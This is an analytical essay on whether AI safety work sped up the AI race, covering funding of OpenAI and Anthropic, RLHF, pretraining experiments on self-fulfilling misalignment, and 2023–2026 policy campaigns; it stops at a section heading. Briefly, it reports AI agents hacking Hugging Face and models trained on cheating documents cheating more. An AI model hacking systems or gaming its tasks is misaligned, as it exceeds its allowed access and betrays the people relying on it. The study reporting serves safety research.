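Fear of AI and rivalry with DeepMind both contributed to the founding of OpenAI in 2015. Hagey traces the company partly to conversations between Thiel and Sam Altman about DeepMind's progress. The podcast episode *The Scouts* describes a gathering earlier in 2015 of people building AI, such as Hassabis and Ilya Sutskever, and people worried about it, including Yudkowsky and Elon Musk. Musk, Altman and Sutskever were among OpenAI's founders. Altman later said that Yudkowsky had been "critical in the decision to start OpenAI". But Altman may have enjoyed exaggerating the role of Yudkowsky, who is one of the company's fiercest critics.

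The largest contribution from AI safety donors came two years later, when Open Philanthropy (2017), now called Coefficient Giving, recommended a grant to OpenAI of $30 million over three years. OpenAI had asked about money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy proposed general support instead, although most of OpenAI's work at the time was on making AI more capable. In return, Karnofsky, who then ran Open Philanthropy, joined OpenAI's board and helped oversee its safety work. Open Philanthropy expected this partnership to do more good than the money. It reasoned that if powerful AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence than any group that worked only on safety.

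Open Philanthropy disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, advised it and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. These ties are a reason to want an outside opinion of the grant, though they don't show that it was a mistake.

Hoffman (2017) argued in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* that OpenAI mainly gained an endorsement as a safety project from Open Philanthropy's grant, and that the money mattered less. By his count, the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined.

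Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder who provides most of Open Philanthropy's money, denies that its grant to OpenAI sped up AI. OpenAI already existed, and Moskovitz puts the chance that it would never have started without the grant at "effectively 0%". He thinks that without the grant, OpenAI would most likely have raised commercial money before 2019 or received more from its first donors. If he is right, the grant may have delayed OpenAI from becoming a profit-seeking business.

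A reader disagreed, comparing AI research to drawing balls from an urn. If each experiment costs $1 million and has a 1% chance of producing an impressive model, OpenAI has a 63% chance of at least one success with $100 million, and another $30 million raises this to 73%. With $1 billion, success is almost certain with or without the grant. OpenAI's first backers had pledged up to $1 billion, but the company later said it had received about $130 million in total donations. The $30 million grant was nearly a quarter of that, so it may have mattered more than it would have if the pledges had been paid in full, unless somebody else would have replaced it.

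There is little public evidence of what the board seat achieved. Moskovitz says Karnofsky encouraged OpenAI's leaders to spend time on safety, but it is hard to know what they would have done without him. The board's power was also limited. In November 2023, after Karnofsky had left, the board fired Altman, but he returned within days because most of the staff threatened to leave.

### Anthropic and the case for a careful leader

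Anthropic owes more to AI safety than either of the other companies. Dario and Daniela Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI around the start of 2021 to found a company that would put more emphasis on safety. Some of them had helped build GPT-3, the best-known language model of the time. Tallinn led Anthropic's first funding round, which raised $124 million, and Moskovitz also invested. Sam Bankman-Fried, then a major donor to effective altruism, led a $580 million round in 2022. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and it has supplied much of AI safety's money.

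Anthropic's founders might have raised the money elsewhere, since few people had their experience and Google and Amazon both invested heavily in the company in 2023. Without any funding, they might have stayed at OpenAI, where they would have contributed to both the safety work and the race to build better models.

Anthropic's defence is that powerful AI is coming anyway, so it is better to have safety-focused companies among the leaders than to leave the field to others. As evidence of restraint, the company can point to the first version of Claude, which it trained in the spring of 2022 but did not release that year. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and Anthropic followed with Claude in March 2023. When a careful company holds back a product, it delays public access only until a rival releases a similar one.

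Whether a careful company makes the world safer depends on how much safer it is than its rivals and how much its presence makes them hurry. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 20% if an ordinary company is the first to build superhuman AI and 10% if a careful company is. Adding a careful company with a one-in-three chance of being first lowers the overall risk from 20% to 16.7%. But if the extra competition raises the risk by more than 3.3 percentage points whoever wins, founding the company does net harm. If the careful company's own risk is 18%, competition needs to add only 0.7 points to cancel the benefit.

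Nobody has measured any of these quantities, but people who have worked at Anthropic have given opinions. Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, says that competition pushes every leading company to invest too little in safety. Shortly before he wrote, hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Benton thinks Anthropic had avoided an incident that bad partly through luck. If he is right, the gap between careful and ordinary companies may be closer to two points than ten.

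### Staying or leaving in autumn 2026

Benton had just left Anthropic to join METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. The same week he explained his decision, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and publicly attacked its safety practices. These departures set off an argument about whether people who care about safety should work at companies like Anthropic.

Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped make modern AI possible, urged employees who prioritize safety to leave frontier AI companies. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026), he says that safety teams are not slowing the race enough, partly because their work can conflict with the companies' goal of making the next model easier to release. He also warns against motivated reasoning, writing that he played down the dangers for years because he wanted to keep doing work he loved.

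Bengio concedes that company staff have far more information and resources than outsiders. Another argument for staying is that less conscientious people would replace them, a dilemma that Benton says many of his former colleagues face. The strength of this argument depends on how much less the replacement would do for safety. If a replacement would do 80% as much as the current researcher, the company loses only a fifth of that researcher's safety work, and leaving is better for safety if the researcher would achieve more than that fifth in a job outside.

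Staff also have some influence over company policy. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reports that researchers and other employees say they helped persuade OpenAI to stop resisting regulation and work more closely with state legislators. The company backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last moment, an independent auditing bill in California. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company ultimately based its positions on what it saw in its own technology. Executives were also responding to public anger and safety incidents, so OpenAI might have changed course without pressure from its staff.

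This influence depends on the threat to leave. Curi says the best researchers are so scarce that some have pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars, and an OpenAI investor said AI company leaders must take safety seriously to keep them. If everyone worried about safety left at once, they would lose this influence. Many of the researchers with the most bargaining power also gained it by making AI more capable, so gaining influence this way may speed up the race. Companies also have limits on what they will accept. OpenAI fired three employees in early October, saying they had mishandled sensitive information.

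Most people in this dispute have a stake in it. Bengio runs LawZero, a nonprofit that is trying to build safer AI and wants to recruit the people he is addressing. Many who stay own shares in their employers. Williams (2026) argues in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* that the whole effective altruism movement has grown too close to the companies. If Karnofsky is right that AI would slow only slightly without these employees, staying is fairly harmless, but a mass departure could not achieve much by itself.

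### Human feedback and ChatGPT

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards the answers people prefer, is the best-documented case of safety research that made AI more useful. Christiano worked on it at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (Christiano, 2023), he says he saw it as a simple first step towards aligning AI. RLHF could fail if people cannot judge the consequences of what a system does, so he wanted to develop better methods, such as having AI systems debate each other to help a human decide. But most researchers he spoke to before 2017 thought that even basic RLHF would need too much expensive human labour, so they had little interest in fixing its deeper problems.

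The first project worked surprisingly well. A team at OpenAI had applied the method to language models by 2019, and Christiano's group then improved it until it seemed ready for products. Other colleagues developed it further, and OpenAI used it to train ChatGPT.

Replying to Christiano's post, a critic argued that RLHF was almost the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, which had come out two and a half years earlier and never became as popular. RLHF gave developers finer control over what a chatbot said, including whether it said anything offensive. The critic estimated that ChatGPT had sped up AI as much as $10 billion of extra investment would have, partly by setting off a race between Google and Microsoft.

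Christiano replied that the underlying model had improved a great deal since GPT-3 and that ChatGPT was free and easy to use. He said people had not realised how good language models had become and would have found out soon anyway. He thought OpenAI could have had much the same success by training the model to imitate good conversations, without RLHF.

The two disagreed less once they put numbers on their claims. The critic guessed that total investment in AI was $200 billion to $500 billion a year, and Christiano accepted that ChatGPT might have added $10 billion to a total that large. He thought releasing ChatGPT had brought powerful AI forward by one to four weeks, while the critic thought 8 to 16 weeks. The critic credited RLHF with at least half of ChatGPT's effect, which would be at least four to eight weeks. Christiano guessed that his own work at OpenAI had sped up progress by a few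 tenths of a percent over about four years, or a few days in total.

The available comparisons cannot show who was right. Shortly before ChatGPT, OpenAI released two versions of GPT-3.5, one trained with full RLHF and one without, and Christiano saw only modest differences between them. But OpenAI had trained the version without full RLHF to imitate the answers people rated highest, so it had also learned from human feedback. A few months later, Microsoft released a chatbot that insulted and threatened users. The critic believed Microsoft had trained it without RLHF and took its behaviour as evidence that the method was commercially essential. Others blamed poor training instead, since older models without RLHF did not share some of its faults.

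Even a difference of several weeks might not matter much. If losing a year of preparation raised the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point, bringing powerful AI forward by four weeks would add 0.08 points, and 16 weeks would add 0.3 points. RLHF would have done net good if it reduced the danger by more than this added risk. Like Karnofsky, Christiano thinks people would have made little use of extra time in those years, and that researchers learn most from systems close to being dangerous.

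Christiano's case for the benefits is weaker than it looks, though. He had expected methods such as debate to start working on fairly small models, but they needed models about 100 times larger. He concedes that researchers could have waited for others to develop RLHF and worked on something else in the meantime. He also thinks critics would have a better argument for harm if they focused on the fact that people motivated by safety helped to train large language models at all.

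### Training AI on text about dangerous AI

Writing about AI safety could also have made AI behave worse. Language models learn from web text, including research papers and stories about AI systems that deceive people or resist being shut down. A model asked to play an AI assistant might base its behavior on these descriptions. Researchers call this self-fulfilling misalignment.

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea by training four small language models on data that differed only in its content about AI. One model trained on ordinary web text, and another trained on the same text with most discussion of AI removed. The other two trained on ordinary text plus millions of invented documents, which made up about 1% of their training data. One of these two got documents describing AI systems behaving badly in high-stakes situations, and the other got documents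 describing them behaving well.

The researchers then gave the models 4,174 questions, each with a safe and a harmful course of action. An AI model wrote the questions, some from articles on AI safety and others from textbook chapters on it. The invented documents covered the same situations as the article questions but not the textbook ones, so the textbook questions tested whether any effect carried over to new situations.

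| What the model read about AI | Harmful choices, article questions | Harmful choices, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra text about AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Extra text about AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

Removing discussion of AI made the models choose harmful actions less often, so what people write about AI seems to affect how models answer. The extra text about bad behaviour had a much smaller effect, and none on the textbook questions. A model that picked answers at random would score 50%, so a model that scored 51% may have had no consistent preference for the safe answer, rather than a learned preference for the harmful one.

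Companies train their models further before releasing them, to make them helpful and safe. Tice and colleagues put all four models through the same further training, then told them to be helpful, honest and harmless. The model initially trained on ordinary text still chose the harmful action 34% of the time on the article questions, compared with 9% for the one trained on text about good behaviour. But the model trained on extra text about bad behaviour now did better than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest it may be easier to train a model out of bad behaviour it has already learned to recognise. When they added the examples of bad behaviour only near the end of the initial training, some of the harm remained after the further training.

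In an earlier experiment with a similar result, Anthropic researchers trained a model on documents describing AI that cheats at its tasks, and the model cheated more. Further training removed the most serious cheating.

These results are only weak evidence that warnings about AI have backfired. Tice and colleagues removed almost all discussion of AI, including science fiction and news, so it is unclear how much of the effect came from AI safety writing. Their models were far smaller than the leading ones and only had to choose between two written answers. The researchers also trained just one model of each kind, so some of the differences could be due to chance.

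Any harm would also be fairly easy to prevent. Adding the good examples only at the end of the initial training lowered the rate of harmful choices after the later training to about 15%, compared with 13% when the model had read them throughout. It also lowered average scores on general tests of ability by two to four percentage points. Many of the good examples described an AI considering a harmful action and rejecting it, so writers don't have to stop discussing the danger.

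### Why the dates do not settle it

People worried about AI helped DeepMind find its first major investor, gave OpenAI money, started Anthropic and developed RLHF. The net effect of these actions is unknown. Working it out would require estimates of how much later powerful AI would have arrived without them, how careful its builders would have been, and what other people would have done with the extra time.

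Warnings about powerful AI came before the race to build it, which seems to support the critics, but the same order could have occurred if the warnings had no effect. As computers became faster and neural networks improved, more people would have noticed that powerful AI was possible. Some would have worried and others would have started companies, whether or not the two groups ever met. In 2017, Google researchers trying to improve machine translation developed the transformer, the design behind today's language models.

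Dates can rule out some claims. For example, a grant made in 2017 cannot have caused the founding of OpenAI in 2015. Showing that AI safety work did speed up the race requires evidence of what would have happened without it, such as records showing which other investors would have backed DeepMind in 2010 or which companies would have hired Anthropic's founders in 2021.

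## What followed AI safety's policy pushes and campaigns, 2023 to 2026

None of the eight main AI safety efforts from 2023 to 2026 has clearly backfired, though they met strong opposition. Advocates asked companies to pause, governments to regulate and voters to pay attention. Their opponents responded with a veto, a repeal and tens of millions of dollars in election spending.

### The 2023 pause letter

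In March 2023, a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks, published an open letter. In it, the institute asked all AI companies to stop training more powerful systems for at least six months, and governments to impose a pause if the companies would not. More than 30,000 people signed, including Bengio and Musk.

No company paused, and Musk founded an AI company, xAI, that year. Sam Altman said in April that OpenAI was not training GPT-5, but he also criticised the letter, so the letter probably wasn't the reason. Some researchers who study AI's present harms complained that the letter advertised the companies' products by exaggerating how powerful those products were.

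Supporters of the March 2023 pause letter say it made it respectable to talk about extinction from AI. Two months later the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement saying that reducing this risk should be a global priority, and in November Britain hosted the first international summit on AI safety. But ChatGPT and GPT-4 had already alarmed many politicians, who might have acted without the letter.

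There is little sign that the letter turned the public against a pause. In polls that spring, 58% to 61% of Americans supported a six-month pause, depending on the question's wording.

### Biden's executive order and its repeal

In October 2023 President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI. It required companies to tell the government if they were training a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and to share the results of their safety tests. No known model had used that much computing at the time. Biden's administration also set up an AI Safety Institute to test models.

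A president can issue an executive order, or cancel a predecessor's, without Congress. The Republican platform of July 2024 promised to repeal Biden's order, and Donald Trump revoked it on his first day back in office in January 2025.

The order may have helped make AI safety look like a Democratic cause. But Trump cancelled dozens of Biden's orders on many subjects that day, so he might have cancelled this one whatever it contained. Much of the conservative criticism was about the order's sections on discrimination, and a narrower order might have caused less offence.

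The repeal mostly returned the government to where it had been before the order. The institute survived under a new name, with less emphasis on safety, and kept testing models. The order therefore probably did a little good. It backfired only if it made Trump more hostile to AI regulation, and his supporters in the technology industry had already given him other reasons to oppose regulation.

### California's veto and second attempt

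California's SB 1047, which state senator Scott Wiener introduced in 2024, was much stricter. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write safety plans, hire outside auditors and be able to shut the models down. The state could have sued developers over serious harm.

OpenAI, Google, Meta and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed SB 1047, California's AI safety bill. After amendments, Anthropic said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. The legislature passed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, arguing that a law aimed only at the largest models could give people a false sense of security.

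Newsom then asked a group of experts for advice, and their report recommended more transparency. Wiener followed that recommendation in a new bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed exactly a year after the veto. The law requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents to the state, and it protects employees who report dangers. It does not require outside audits.

This resembles the hypothetical campaign for audits described earlier. Using the same scores, SB 1047 backfired only if, without the bill, California would have had a better than 60% chance of passing a moderate law with outside inspection. That probability seems far too high, since Newsom had a year to ask for more than disclosure and did not.

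The fight also did not make audits too controversial to mention, since OpenAI itself later backed an auditing bill in California.

The fight over SB 1047 did harm mainly by bringing AI investors into state politics. Leading the Future, the industry's biggest election group, began 11 months after the veto. It was modelled on a group that the cryptocurrency industry had used successfully in the 2024 elections, as *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) explains. But AI investors could have copied that group without SB 1047, because they also faced proposals on chatbots, copyright and data centres.

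### New York's RAISE Act

New York's RAISE Act followed a similar course. State assembly member Alex Bores and a state senator sponsored it, and the legislature passed it in June 2025. The original bill would have barred companies from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of very serious harm.

New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, after negotiating changes that brought it close to California's SB 53. The changes removed the ban on risky releases and cut the largest fine from $30 million to $3 million. The final law still gives companies only 72 hours to report a serious incident, compared with 15 days in California.

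Supporters can point out that two large states now have similar rules, which makes it harder for companies to call those rules unworkable. Critics in AI safety can reply that the industry weakened both laws before they passed. Those changes made the laws less useful than their sponsors hoped, but not worse than having no laws. The New York law doesn't take effect until January 2027, so nobody can yet say how well it works.

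### Chip export controls and Chinese substitutes

The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. Officials mainly wanted to slow China's military. Many people in AI safety also support the controls, because a larger American lead might leave more time for caution. *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* (Irwin, Hashim and Ford, 2026) describes limits on chip exports as one of the AI safety lobby's main demands.

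The controls made chips harder to get. The founder of DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI company, said in 2024 that the shortage of chips was a bigger problem for him than money. Trump loosened the controls in December 2025 by allowing Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, to sell China a more powerful chip in return for a share of the revenue.

Critics say the export controls on AI chips led China to develop substitutes faster. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the policy a failure in 2025 and said Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to 50%. Huang had an interest in ending the controls, but Chinese chipmakers such as Huawei did gain customers that would probably have preferred Nvidia. Defenders reply that China was already spending heavily to make its own chips, and that separate limits on chipmaking equipment have slowed that effort.

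Both sides could be right at different times. Suppose that without controls China would import a million chips a year and make 200,000. The controls cut imports to 300,000 a year, but Chinese factories make 200,000 extra chips in the first year, 400,000 extra in the second, and so on. China then gets fewer chips than it otherwise would for three years and more from the fourth year on. By the end of the sixth year, it has made up the whole shortfall.

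In this example, the controls have worked if powerful AI arrives in the third year, but if it arrives in the tenth, they have left China with more chips than it would otherwise have had. Fully judging the controls also requires knowing whether they made China less willing to negotiate over AI, which is even harder to measure.

### Attempts to override state laws

As states passed more AI laws, the industry asked Congress to override them. In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws as part of a tax and spending bill. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. Supporters tried again in a defence bill later that year and failed.

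In a December 2025 executive order, Trump then directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal money from the states. The order could not repeal state laws, and Hochul signed the RAISE Act about a week later.

Safety advocates may deserve some of the blame for this, since their state bills gave the industry a reason to seek an override. But most of the more than a thousand AI bills that states considered in 2025 had nothing to do with catastrophic risk. Governors and attorneys general from both parties opposed the ban because it would have weakened their powers and blocked laws protecting children. Safety groups were only one part of this coalition, but they helped defeat a measure that would have blocked laws like SB 53.

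### The fight over Alex Bores

Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, began in August 2025 with about $100 million. Super PACs can raise and spend unlimited money on elections as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. The network favors light regulation and a single national law that overrides state laws. Its largest donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. A rival network that favors stronger safeguards, Public First, began a few months later with substantial support from Anthropic.

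Their biggest fight was over Bores, who ran in a June 2026 Democratic congressional primary in New York City. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Bores came second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety.

Leading the Future could claim to have defeated Bores, the sponsor of an AI law, which might discourage other legislators from sponsoring one. But it had spent $8.1 million, and the winner also supported AI safety. Public First spent nearly twice as much on the losing side. Its money may have narrowed Bores's loss, though half as much might have had the same effect.

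It would be hard to identify any legislators whom the race frightened into silence. But Sledge found that AI super PACs, including Leading the Future, avoided close races afterwards, and that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general elections by late October. Campaign finance experts told him that the groups had realised how unpopular AI had become.

### The November results

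Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026. Leading the Future spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, a Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina, more than it spent in any other competitive race. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won. Voters also opposed data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures.

*The AI factions*, a guide by Gage (2026), gives the results for each side. Leading the Future lost all three of its competitive races. Public First supported candidates from both parties, and four of its Democrats won, including Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53. Two other groups, which attack politicians they consider too close to the AI industry, targeted 11 candidates, all of whom lost.

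That last record is less impressive than it sounds. Both groups targeted the Ohio senator Jon Husted, so together they targeted only ten different candidates, nine of them Republicans. Democrats gained more than 40 House seats, so many of the nine would probably have lost anyway.

Party also explains nearly all of the other results. Gage names 13 candidates whom Leading the Future or Public First supported in notable races. All five Democrats won, and seven of the eight Republicans lost. Only one of Public First's five Republicans won, which suggests that voters were not mainly motivated by a desire for stricter AI rules. In one Florida district, Public First's Republican lost to a Democrat backed by Leading the Future.

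Voters had other reasons to reject Republicans. Newton (2026) notes in *The AI backlash needs a plan* that exit polls showed anger about prices, corruption and the conflict with Iran. In another exit poll, which Gage cites, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a major or crucial factor in their vote. But people can name several major factors, and those who already planned to vote Democratic may have been more likely to name this one.

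The ballot measures are better evidence about AI, because voters could oppose a data centre without choosing a party. But many people dislike data centres for their noise, water use and effect on electricity bills, so the measures are weaker evidence about AI safety.

### Why the spending totals differ

Published totals for AI election spending range from about $50 million to $79 million. Stan gives the highest total, which comes from a tracker run by the writer Molly White and covers 68 House and Senate seats. Gage gives $72.3 million, using a tracker run by the news site Transformer. Sledge's $50.7 million covers only the two largest networks' spending in the primaries.

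Trackers have to decide which groups count as AI groups, and they stop counting on different days. Gage's figures run to November 6, but the groups' final reports were not due until December 3. Official records showed $3.2 million in support for Graham, while news reports gave $4.8 million. For the Bores race, Stan's figures add up to about $23 million, but Sledge gives $21.3 million.

The amount a group raises can also differ from what it spends on elections. Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First's nonprofit arm but, Sledge reports, barred it from spending the donations on elections. A count of spending on congressional candidates also leaves out staff, polling and state races.

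Safety advocates may have helped provoke a well-funded opposition, but by Gage's figures, they and their allies spent $44.4 million supporting stricter rules, while the industry's groups spent $27.9 million.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic because AI companies were developing the technology irresponsibly. He had spent three years on the initial training of AI models there and at OpenAI. Evan Hubinger, who led Anthropic's alignment science team, replied that Coxon was right and that the company did not yet have a plan, according to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026).

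The post had more than 100 million views within days. It also led three senators from opposite ends of the AI debate to support the same bill, as The News International reported in *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026).

Public attention to AI rose quickly. *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the progressive polling project Navigator Research, tracks the share of Americans who put AI among the five issues that most need the government's attention. That share was 7% in December 2025, 11% in August 2026, 16% in September and 21% in early October. It rose by about half a point a month until August and about five points a month after that.

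The timing suggests that Coxon's resignation helped, but it was not the only cause. OpenAI's agents had recently hacked another company, an election was approaching, and data centres were already a major issue. More than 1,000 employees of AI companies had also called in July for ways to slow development.

### The counter-campaign and the White House

Within two days, the conservative site Townhall had published *The Story Behind the Resignation of an Anthropic AI Researcher* (Bolt, 2026), which questioned Coxon's account. On September 14, Trump called himself "the Hoax Buster" and compared fears of an AI takeover to warnings about climate change (RTL Today, *Truth Social posts*, 2026). He also said that he was a sufficient guardrail and that efforts to limit AI were part of a "SICK conspiracy" (ABC News, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'*, 2026).

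*Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026) is the most detailed account of the counter-campaign. Johnston used AI tools to collect more than 10,000 posts from X and sorted them into nine kinds of attack, such as calling effective altruism a "doomer cult" or linking AI safety to the "woke left". Every kind became much more common right after the resignation. Many of the busiest accounts had links to Leading the Future, Andreessen Horowitz, other industry groups or the White House.

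Johnston runs the Midas Project, which campaigns for tougher oversight of AI companies, so he has an interest in presenting the criticism as an industry operation. He also looked for accounts that were making these attacks, so his search can't show what share of the whole debate they made up. A sudden rise in criticism doesn't prove coordination, because everyone was reacting to the same news. He acknowledges that safety groups are well funded too, and that some of the loudest critics had no known ties to the industry.

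His evidence does show that people with money and power joined in. But Trump had opposed AI regulation since his first week back in office, so the resignation probably made him more vocal without changing his position much. Raw Story's *Existential threat divides White House* (2026) describes his administration as quietly split over whether to rein in AI.

The resignation could have made a federal law more likely even if it made Trump more hostile. Suppose Congress had a 20% chance of passing a strong AI law and Trump had a 50% chance of signing it, for a 10% chance overall. If the resignation raised the chance of passage to 50% and lowered the chance of Trump signing to 30%, the overall chance would have risen to 15%. With a 50% chance of passage, the resignation would have backfired if the chance of Trump signing fell below 20%.

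### Opinion by party before and after

Many advocates feared that campaigning would split the public by party. In October 2025 Clearer Thinking, a website that runs psychological studies, found that Americans' political views had no significant effect on how much they worried about AI overall. A year later the parties were further apart.

YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* provides the best comparison over time. Liberals and conservatives were about equally worried in 2023, but by September 2026 they were 17 points apart. Two polls from late September found gaps on other questions, one in YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) and one by AP-NORC in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026).

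| Poll | Question | Liberals or Democrats | Conservatives or Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, 2023 | Worried that AI will end humanity | 42% | 45% |
| YouGov, September 2026 | Worried that AI will end humanity | 61% | 44% |
| YouGov, September 18–21, 2026 | AI's risks are very serious | 53% | 29% |
| AP-NORC, September 24–28, 2026 | AI is developing too fast | about 75% | about 50% |
| Navigator Research, October 2026 | Want more regulation of AI | 74% | 61% |

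The gap opened because liberals became more worried while conservatives hardly changed. Opinion therefore polarised without a backfire, at least on this question. YouGov's two figures are more than three years apart, so we can't tell from them how much of the change followed Coxon's resignation. Some of the gap was probably older, since in an earlier YouGov survey 46% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans were concerned that a technology might end the human race.

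Republicans and Democrats disagree more about how dangerous AI is than about whether to regulate it. Most Republicans want more regulation, and support for it among all Americans rose from 60% in December 2025 to 66% in October 2026. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found 86% support for independent safety standards for AI companies.

That support may weaken when a policy involves a trade-off. In a Politico poll, 63% of Americans saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, but they were split on whether to slow AI development if it meant falling behind other countries. Trump's voters cared particularly about staying ahead, according to *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026). Opponents of an AI law can therefore win over some of its supporters by warning about China.

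Neither party had a clear advantage on AI in September. A New York Times/Siena poll gave Republicans a small lead on handling AI, as Rothschild (2026) reported in *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI*. A week later, Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* gave Democrats a significant lead. Pollsters often get different results, so this is poor evidence that opinion changed during the week. In the AP-NORC poll, about four in ten Americans trusted neither party.

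### Anton Leicht's warning

In 2025 the policy writer Anton Leicht argued against building a popular movement for AI safety. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* sets out his case and disagrees with it. Leicht thinks the field's main strengths are its credible experts and the public's vague support for regulation, and that a badly run movement could damage both. He also expects that a movement trying to address everyone's worries about AI would drop extinction risk, because issues like data centres and child safety draw bigger crowds.

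He has been wrong about public support so far, since more Americans wanted regulation in October 2026 than a year earlier. His fear about extinction risk looks more reasonable, because data centres dominated the ballot measures and progressive Democrats have united around limits on data centres and protection for workers. But Irwin and colleagues expect the new Congress to consider independent audits and bans on superintelligence as well. Popular causes may have helped put these ideas on the agenda.

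The evidence on credibility is mixed. In April 2026 someone threw a petrol bomb at Altman's house. The suspect had posted 34 messages in the forum of the campaign group PauseAI, which condemned the attack. A year earlier, the Center for AI Safety had parted with its new head of public engagement about two weeks after hiring him, when recordings emerged of him talking about burning down AI labs. These are the kinds of accident Leicht had in mind, but no poll shows that they reduced trust in AI safety experts.

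Events have not tested Leicht's warning very well, because something other than a mass movement changed public opinion. A protest in San Francisco in March 2026 drew a couple of hundred people at most. Six months later, Coxon reached millions as an expert from inside a leading company, with the kind of credibility Leicht wanted to protect.

Alex McCoy of Humans First, an advocacy group, told Transformer that Congress will act on AI whatever safety advocates do, and that organised groups will decide what the law contains. If he is right, AI would have become a political issue even if safety advocates had stayed quiet, and their silence would have left other people to write the law.

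### Grading the pushes

These grades compare each effort with what would probably have happened without it. They cover effects on AI policy and politics, because nobody can yet measure whether any of these efforts lowered the chance of a catastrophe. No effort is graded "harmed", but three of the eight are too recent or too slow to judge, and some of those could still turn out badly.

| Push | Grade | Main reason |
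|---|---|---|
| 2023 pause letter | No clear effect | Nobody paused, and ChatGPT might have started the same debate |
| Biden's executive order | Helped | The testing institute outlasted the repeal, though the gain was small |
| SB 1047, then SB 53 | Helped | California got a disclosure law and was unlikely to have passed a stronger one |
| RAISE Act | Too early to say | The law takes effect in January 2027 |
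| Chip export controls | Too early to say | China got fewer foreign chips but had more reason to make its own |
| Opposing the override of state laws | Helped | Congress did not block laws like SB 53 in 2025 |
| Public First's election spending | No clear effect | Bores lost to a candidate with similar views, and party explains most of the November results |
| Coxon's resignation | Too early to say | Attention rose and so did opposition, and the new Congress has not yet met |

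## Putting a number on the backfire rate

Nobody has measured how often AI safety efforts backfire, but combining evidence from other fields with AI safety's own short record gives a rough estimate. Every input in the calculations below is illustrative, and changing the inputs changes the estimate a lot.

### Choosing a reference class

Before counting anything, an evaluator has to say what counts as harm. Here, an effort did harm if it left AI policy worse after three years than it would otherwise have been. The evaluator then needs a reference class. Four of the candidates come with a figure:

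| Reference class | Share that did harm | Main problem when applied to AI advocacy |
|---|---|---|
| Crime-prevention programmes | 3.4% detected, perhaps 16% to 31% with small harms included | The programmes had no organised opponents |
| Political advertisements | Under 1% to 13% | The tests measured opinions within minutes |
| Aid in conflict zones | 41% | The opponents were armed, and their attacks counted as harm |
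| Arms-control efforts accused of backfiring | 0% to 29% | Historians know these cases because someone accused them |

AI advocacy also has a longer chain of effects than most of these. An advertisement only has to change a viewer's mind, while an AI campaign has to raise public concern, the concern has to produce a law, the law has to change what companies do, and the change has to make AI safer. Suppose each of these four links has a 10% chance of working in reverse. Two reversals cancel out, so the campaign does harm if one or three links reverse, which happens about 30% of the time. With more links, the figure gets closer to 50%.

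Each campaign also happens only once, and its result can't be averaged with repeats. Researchers had 32 studies of boot camps, so one unlucky result did little to distort the total. But a second attempt to pass a major AI safety law in Congress will face different opponents from the first.

People also disagree about the goal of AI safety work, whereas everyone involved in a truancy programme wants children to go to school. In *Quotes*, Karnofsky raises the possibility that alignment research would keep humans permanently in charge of a future that wiser AI systems would have run better. Few campaigners believe this, but anyone who does would count a successful safety law as a harm.

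AI safety efforts face organised opponents and depend on long chains of cause and effect, which are both reasons to expect them to backfire more often than crime prevention does. Their campaigns are also one-off and their goals disputed, which mainly makes any estimate of the backfire rate less certain.

### From 16% to 26%

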